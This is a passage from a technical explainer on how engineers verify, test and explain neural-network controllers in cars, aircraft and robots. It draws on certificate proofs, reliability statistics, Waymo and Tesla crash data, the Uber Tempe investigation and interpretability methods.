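A path from a safe start would have to cross the line B = 0 to reach danger, and the third condition rules that out. But in a loop that moves in steps, a path could jump over the line. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) therefore uses the condition that B does not increase from one step to the next.

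For the braking car, whose brakes can deliver 8 m/s², one could choose

B = v²/12 − d

The fraction is the distance the car needs to stop when it brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s and 50 m, B is about −17, so the first condition holds. If the car is still moving when d reaches zero, B is positive, as the second condition requires. With a command a, B changes at the rate v·(1 − a/6), which is negative whenever a moving car brakes harder than 6 m/s². To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, an engineer only has to show that the controller commands more than 6 m/s² whenever d = v²/12. For a network, this is a property of single outputs, so a verifier can check it over any chosen range of speeds. (If the controller issues commands only ten times a second, B needs an extra margin, as the written rule did.)

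This proof does not use the reason for any command, so it works the same way for a written rule, a network fitted to driving data or a network with evolved weights. This is strong evidence that analysis does not depend on the missing reasons in step 2 of the 2013 argument. The proof does require the equation for the car and a suitable B. A suitable B is easy to find here but usually much harder to find for a plant with many variables.

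*Vancomycert* describes a method, VerSAILLE, that makes the same reduction systematically. It takes a set of commands already proved safe for the plant and derives a property for the network. Any network with that property is guaranteed to keep the plant safe for unlimited time. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, instead compares the network with an existing controller. Attala replaces a Segway robot's feedback formula with a network and proves that the new system's outputs differ from the old ones by no more than a fixed amount.

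Evolved controllers can have barrier functions too. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues used an evolutionary search to set the weights of a network that steers a simulated car along a path. They then simulated the car from random starts and fitted a candidate B to the runs. The solver dReal checked the three conditions for all states in the region, and whenever it found a counterexample, they generated a new candidate. The resulting B gave an ellipse that contains the starting states and that the car can never leave.

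The proof took 55 seconds for a network with 10 neurons, 746 seconds with 300 and 153 seconds with 1,000, so larger networks did not always take longer. However, the proofs used a simple model in which the car moves at constant speed along a straight path and turns exactly as the network commands.

### Learning a certificate with the controller

Avoiding danger is not always enough, since a drone that must hover also has to return to its position after a gust of wind. To prove this, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl:

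1. V is zero at the target state.
2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. Away from the target, every step of the loop lowers V.

For the exact loop in the ten-step example, V = x² will do, because halving x divides V by four. For a complicated machine nobody may be able to guess V, so researchers train a second network to compute it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, proceed as follows:

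1. They train the controller network to copy a standard linear feedback formula, since training often fails if it starts from random commands.
2. They train V for this controller.
3. They train both networks together. A search regularly looks for states where V fails to fall, and these states join the training data.
4. A solver divides the region into boxes and tries to prove for each one that V falls. If it fails, the troublesome states go back into training.

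They can build V so that the first two conditions hold whatever the weights are, which leaves only the third to prove. Even when all three hold in the checked region, a path might jump out of it while V is still falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V just outside the region and certify only states with a lower V, because V would have to rise before the machine could leave from one of those states.

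The method worked on a pendulum and a path-following task, but the researchers excluded a small neighbourhood of the target because V falls so little there that the solver cannot confirm the third condition. The ten-step example has the same limitation when u is only known to lie within 0.1 of x. The bound on x stops shrinking at 0.1, so the proof shows that the machine gets close to the target but not that it reaches it.

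*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses a similar search for counterexamples for plants whose parameters vary. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a network that holds an iron ball at a set height. Numerical calculations suggested that the controller also works from many states that the proof does not cover. A valid certificate can thus cover only some of the states from which a controller works, and failure to find a certificate does not show that a controller is unsafe.

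Training can also make a separate final check unnecessary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a barrier network on whole sets of states instead of single points, so the barrier is valid once training converges. The networks in one of its experiments had at most ten neurons per layer, and the shallowest could not verify the more complex systems. Deeper networks are a problem for solver-based methods because solving time can grow exponentially, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026).

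In this research, the certificate V is often itself a neural network, and nobody can explain why it has a particular value at a particular state. The proof is still valid because it depends only on whether that value falls as the system runs.

### A camera in the loop

All these proofs assume that the controller receives measured quantities such as speed and distance. With a camera in the loop, someone also has to describe which image the controller will receive in each state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this with a generator network, like the one in VNN-COMP that draws a vehicle from its distance. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

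Their case is a Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A network looks at the image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A formula then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers collected 10,000 simulated images and trained a generator to draw the runway from p, θ and two other numbers, which represent other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator to the estimating network reduced the inputs from 128 pixels to four numbers.

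The analysis divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every image the generator can produce, and the equations of motion determined which cells the aircraft could enter next. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centre line within 16 seconds. After that, the set of reachable cells stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

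The proof covers only images the generator can produce. Its training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs, where the generator often produced faulty images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that they had reduced the 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 grey ones to keep the problem manageable.

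Katz and colleagues estimated how much the generator misses by measuring the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. This suggests that the generator reproduces the simulator's images well, but it does not show how well the generator matches a real camera.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, examined a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. An earlier method, using a generator of grey images, had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the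 other 3,464. It took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

Most of those crashes would happen whatever the networks did, because the car in this model can slow down by at most 7.93 m/s² and so needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. That limit alone makes a crash unavoidable in about 31% of the range, which accounts for roughly nine in ten of the crash cells.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a better generator for colour images. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions a proof covers. They have used it to decide over 80% of the cells so far. But the images still come from a driving simulator, and no proof connects the generator to a real camera.

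The choice of network for estimating distance also involved a trade-off between accuracy and how much could be proved safe. A large network built on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, had an average error of 17 cm, compared with 38 cm for a smaller conventional network. In about ten hours of computing, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and only 10 with the larger one.

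## Estimating reliability by testing

None of these proofs covers a real camera on a real street, so engineers eventually have to run the system and count its failures. They can do this without knowing how the controller works, which makes testing the obvious way to judge an opaque one. Testing works well for common failures, but rare ones can take more trials than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

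Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a car stops in time on all of 1,000 test approaches, the bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, or one in 333. A controller that fails once in 400 approaches would pass such a test about 8% of the time. Failures during the test raise the bound to 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. The rule assumes that the trials resemble real service, that the controller doesn't change and that somebody notices every failure.

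Robot demonstrations are a long way from numbers like these. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) announced a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. One failure in 25 may be tolerable when the result is a dropped part, but it would be dangerous in a car's brakes. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, the true success rate could be from about 51% to 71%, and even a perfect score would have been consistent with a 3% failure rate.

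### One failure in a billion hours

The usual requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, however, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

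In the same year, Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts, such as extrapolating from debugging, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the number of bugs removed rose from one to six. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 bugs had been removed, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

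Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team. Networks trained on the same pictures may well fail on the same inputs too, and showing that they almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single network almost never fails.

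Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. Any greater confidence must be based on something other than the test.

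These arguments concerned ordinary programs, which engineers had written and could read. The number of test hours required depends on the failure rate, so it would be the same for a neural network, a feedback formula or a page of rules. Demonstrating ultra-high reliability is very difficult for an opaque controller, which is consistent with the 2013 argument, but the difficulty does not come from its opacity.

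### What driverless miles now support

Cars have an easier target, because people crash them fairly often. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 270 times the rate aviation allows for one critical system. Their calculation gave these distances:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
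|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

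The fleet has since grown far beyond what they assumed. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo raises that benchmark to account for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

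Independent analysis supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scraped undercarriages, and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%, whereas Waymo's own figure for injury crashes there is 90%. The size of the benefit depends on the comparison, since the two analyses cover different crashes and years, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a per-mile crash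 rate for them.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark. Rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it, and a better controller can do little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

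For ordinary injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, the evidence is now strong. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it varies by city. Waymo's published percentages imply the crash counts in this table, and the bounds follow from the rule of three and its extensions:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
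|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Reliability is hard to estimate in a new city such as Atlanta. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so Waymo's true rate could still be worse than theirs. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo has already had about seven in Atlanta, where the benchmark predicts 55.

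The total mileage almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumed no deaths. *Data*, a 2026 report by the Arizona news site Tucson.com, mentions one death in federal records from June 2025 to May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit by another vehicle. If that death is counted, the requirement rises to 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles to make one.

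That may change sooner than the 2016 figures imply, because a large improvement is easier to detect than a 20% one. If driverless cars really had a death rate 80% below the national one, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing it. Waymo (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

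By then, however, the software will probably have changed many times, and Waymo's figures pool all its versions. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars have had about three, so Waymo can check a new version for ordinary injuries quickly. But to show that one version's death rate is no worse than human drivers', the whole fleet would have to run that version unchanged for about 70 weeks without a death, while passengers and pedestrians bore the risk.

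### Where opacity makes testing weaker

A tester who can read a controller can learn more from each trial. At 20 m/s, the corrected braking rule brakes fully below 37.6 m and not at all above it, so a tester who has read the rule needs only one test on each side of the threshold to cover every distance at that speed. With a large network that works from camera images, success at 30 m and at 50 m does not guarantee success at 40 m.

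A ReLU network's output has no sudden jumps, so inputs that are close enough always give similar outputs. But nobody can tell from the weights alone how close they must be, and small pixel changes misled the traffic-sign networks in the verifiers' competition. For a small network, a verifier can calculate how fast the output changes, and testers can then safely infer how the network behaves on inputs between the ones they tested.

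Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about software in general. Engineers can overload a mechanical part and infer that it will survive normal use, but software fails on particular combinations of events, with no obvious scale of stress. Reading the code can reveal some of those combinations, but inspecting a large neural network helps much less.

Test results also stay useful for less time when a controller is opaque. Most old tests of the braking rule remain informative after the 10 cm correction, because the tester can see from the code that nothing else has changed. A retrained network offers no such assurance, so a cautious tester restarts the count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even with written code, a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not.

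Changed conditions cause the same problem. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and its published comparison excludes freeways. In May 2026 the company paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records contained no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the local crash count had not revealed this weakness.

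### Driving tests for people

A driving test alone can't justify a licence, because by the rule of three, a faultless one-hour test is still consistent with a rate of up to three serious errors an hour. This weakens an argument that defenders of opaque controllers can make, that society already licenses drivers and pilots by testing them without examining their brains.

The examiner also relies on a long record of other people who passed similar tests. A new candidate has eyes and reflexes much like theirs, years of experience of streets, and a strong desire to stay alive, so the examiner only has to check that this person is not an exception. For a new controller, there may be no comparable population to rely on.

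Littlewood and Strigini put a number on this kind of inference. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should give the next one a chance of

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successful projects, the estimated probability that the next one succeeds is 92%, which is far too low for a flight control system. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed measure of resemblance for software.

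The reply does show that people can reasonably trust a system they can't read. It is strongest for a controller with a long record and small, well-understood changes, and weakest for a new design. Unlike a driver's bad habit, which affects one car, a fault in shared software is present in every car of the fleet. But every car's miles also count as evidence about that software, and no human driver could drive 271 million of them.

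### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can save trials by concentrating on situations where failure is likely. A search program can find these without looking inside the controller. It varies a simulated driving scenario, such as the moment a pedestrian steps out or the angle of the sun, keeps the variations that bring the car closest to a collision, and varies those again. The search can use a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning with a reward for causing crashes. It produces a list of failures but doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how rare each scenario is.

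Importance sampling recovers the rate. Testers simulate dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and multiply each failure by a weight:

weight = frequency in real traffic / frequency in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out into low sun on one drive in 100,000, and the controller fails in 10% of those cases, or on one drive in a million. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring that rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and so about 96 million random drives. If every simulated drive includes the pedestrian and the low sun, about 960 drives are enough, with each failure given a weight of 1/100,000.

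The saving depends on choosing the right scenarios. If the controller also fails on one ordinary drive in a million, perhaps because it misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, the 960 drives miss half of all failures. An engineer may be able to find the condition that triggers such a failure in readable code, but with a network, testers have to search widely and keep some ordinary drives in the sample.

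In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) automated the choice. They used data on how people drive to train simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to matter. A real automated car then drove on test tracks among this simulated traffic. After weighting the results to correct for the added danger, they found the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If the same speed-up applied to estimating the death rate, the 8.8 billion miles would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. The result would still depend on how well the traffic model matched real roads.

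Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These simulations provide evidence about fatal crashes that road mileage cannot yet supply, but past crashes by human drivers will not include mistakes that only software makes.

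Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. They wrote that with enough simulated trials, the main doubt becomes whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method for judging whether each run was correct. For example, a simulator that renders fog incorrectly will repeat that error however many trials are run.

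## Finding out why the controller acted as it did

A test record gives the rate at which a controller fails, but an engineer who wants to correct a failure has to know what caused it. Suppose a car brakes at full force on an empty road. The question "why did it brake?" has at least three answers:

- What the system registered: the radar reported an obstacle 30 m ahead.
- Which factor made the difference: a metal plate in the road reflected the radar beam, and without it the car would have driven on.
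- What aim the action served: the car was supposed to stop before any obstacle.

Each answer needs its own evidence. A log can show what the system registered. To find out whether a factor made the difference, someone has to change it and check whether the action changes. The aim may appear only in the design documents, as with the braking formula.

People want explanations for different purposes. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a decision. He used a care robot as an example. Its user should be able to ask the robot why it just did something and get an answer they can understand. A certifying agency needs technical details and test results, and an accident investigator needs a data log like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder.

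Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data.

An engineer can have one kind of transparency without the others. Anyone who knows the written braking rule has functional transparency, but can't say why the car braked last Tuesday without a record of v and d. With a large network, an investigator may have a complete log of the run but no rule shorter than the network itself. Hand-written programs can lack functional transparency too. Creel's example is climate models, to which programmers have added so many improvised fixes that the original algorithm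 no longer describes what the program does.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's log to reconstruct the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman first, and the subsequent classifications came from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

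| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
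| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the woman in time but never predicted that she would cross. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. The designers also had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

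The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to withhold braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It did not alert the operator when this second began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the system's limits on braking (7 m/s²) and on how quickly braking could build up (5 m/s³). Uber had designed the system to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in that situation, without braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

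The logged speeds make it possible to estimate how much each rule mattered. When the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away. Within the system's own limits, it could have stopped in about 42 m (26 m while the braking built up and 16 m at full braking), so a correct prediction then would have left room to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only 22 m remained. Braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later adopted (20 m/s³), the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These figures assume that the brakes follow commands without delay, but they suggest that the failed prediction mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking.

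The log does not record why the classification kept changing. Such classifiers are usually trained networks, but the engineers did not have to interpret one to find this fault. The modules passed each other meaningful quantities, such as a class and a predicted path, and written rules acted on them. The engineers did need to know why the system acted as it did, which supports step 3 of the 2013 argument, but they found the important reasons in the rules and in Uber's decisions.

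Uber then changed its software so that it kept each object's earlier positions after a reclassification, no longer waited one second before acting and could brake hard to make a crash less severe. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through the September 2018 version of the software. That version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. It also contained other changes, so Uber would have had to make the changes one at a time to find out which made the difference.

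The software's behaviour accounts for only part of the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

### Tesla crashes in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. Since version 12, which reached customers in 2024, Tesla has described FSD as a network trained end to end, from camera images to driving commands. Such a network need not include a step that classifies an object as, for example, a bicycle and predicts its path.

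The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system either failed to detect that conditions such as glare had impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

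These findings describe what the system registered, but NHTSA has not published an explanation of why it missed the glare or the vehicles. NHTSA also did not know which cars had received an update to the system that detects poor visibility. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar cases, so the true number may be higher. In March 2026 NHTSA began a deeper investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars.

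Some of the investigators' questions concern people's reasons, which nobody could learn by reading a network. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), NHTSA asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed a warning about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime.

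NHTSA is separately investigating cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline, similar to the one for Tempe, should include how FSD classified each traffic light, what it planned to do and what it displayed to the driver. But one part of a network can produce the red light shown on the screen while another part computes the driving command without using that result. A log entry reading "red light" would then not show that the signal influenced the driving. NHTSA also asks about conflicts between what the system displays and what it plans to do.

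The comparison with Tempe is imperfect. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, and several of the gaps are in company records. NTSB also had a full data set from one test car, while NHTSA is asking about millions of customers' cars and has published only summaries. The contrast is consistent with one large network leaving poorer evidence of why a car acted as it did, but does not prove it.

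Investigators can answer some questions from a log without understanding the network. In June 2026 a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing an occupant. The driver told police that self-driving was on, according to Fortune (2026). Vehicle data in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) show that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, although the investigation is still open. After another Tesla hit a parked patrol car that October, the main evidence that Full Self-Driving was on was still the driver's statement, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Senator Markey's office warned that Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment.

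If the camera images survive, engineers can run them through the network again. They can remove the glare from an image, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network now commands braking. This can identify what made the difference even if no one can interpret the network's weights. The edited image must still look like something the camera might record, because otherwise the network may be reacting to the editing.

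### Heat maps

Editing images one at a time is slow, so engineers often start with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. A simple way to make one is to measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In the small braking network, the example neuron adds 0.315 m/s² to the command for each extra metre per second of speed and subtracts 0.09 m/s² for each extra metre of distance. A heat map shows the results of the same calculation for thousands of pixels.

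In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights do. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same even when the researchers had randomised the higher layers. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the picture, so it may outline a pedestrian convincingly even if the network has learned nothing about pedestrians.

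Heat maps have also misled people about what a controller has learned to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) studied a network that plays Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the network had learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably follow. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

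*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2017) describes maps meant to show which pixels influence PilotNet, a network that turns a camera image into a steering command. The maps highlighted lane markings and parked cars. When the researchers shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the other pixels had much less effect. This is good evidence that the maps highlighted the pixels that mattered, although it does not show what PilotNet would do if the markings disappeared.

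### Explanations with a proof

Instead of trying a few edited inputs, an engineer can use a verifier to prove that some of the inputs are sufficient for a command. Suppose the small braking network commands at least 7.5 m/s² at 20 m/s, with an obstacle 8 m ahead. The engineer fixes the distance at 8 m, lets the speed vary from 15 to 25 m/s, and uses the verifier to check whether the command can fall below 7.5 m/s². If the verifier proves that it can't, the distance alone is sufficient for hard braking within that range of speeds. The speed of 20 m/s alone is not sufficient, because the network commands only 4.1 m/s² at that speed when the obstacle is 50 m ahead.

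*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) does this for images. It looks for a set of pixels whose values guarantee the output even when all the other pixels change by up to a chosen amount. It checks one pixel at a time and keeps only those it cannot prove irrelevant, so a 1,024-pixel image takes about 1,024 calls to the verifier.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method for explaining a network's decision in relation to one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards that mistake. It then searches for the largest number of top-ranked pixels that it can prove can all change by a small amount without "60" scoring higher than "stop". In an example with 16 inputs, the proof fails for all 16 and for the top eight,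 succeeds for four, fails for six and succeeds for five. The search halves the range each time, so a picture of 1,024 pixels needs only about ten proof attempts.

The two guarantees are easy to confuse. VeriX fixes the listed pixels and varies the rest, so its list is sufficient for the output. ViTaX does the reverse, so it proves only that changing the listed pixels, with the rest fixed, is not enough to cause one particular mistake. This does not show that those pixels made the network answer "stop", and ViTaX's basic condition would still hold if a third sign, such as "no passing", scored higher than both "stop" and the mistaken answer.

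Both methods cover only small changes around one image, and neither shows the aim of the action. The proof guarantees that the listed pixels are sufficient, but they can still mean little to an engineer, who has to work out what they have in common.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can look for meaningful quantities among a network's intermediate values instead of tracing its outputs back to pixels. For example, they may train a simple formula, called a probe, to estimate a car's speed from those values. If the probe succeeds, the values contain information about speed, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the values that encode speed and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

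In *Words in Motion*, Tas and Wagner (2025) studied the internal values of networks that forecast how cars and pedestrians will move. Probes could read features such as speed from these values with high accuracy. Tas and Wagner then calculated the difference between the values for fast and slow movement. Adding a multiple of that difference to the internal values while the network was running changed the predicted speed, and the forecasts remained physically plausible.

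Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to OpenVLA and another robot model, π0, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. These models were built from language models, so the researchers could match internal directions to words such as "fast" or "up". Strengthening the corresponding parts of the models changed how the robots moved, in simulation and on a real arm. This shows that some internal features influence actions, but it does not fully explain any one action, which may depend on thousands of features that nobody has named.

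Researchers disagree about where to look for such features. On the standard view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, and researchers have to train another network to separate them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

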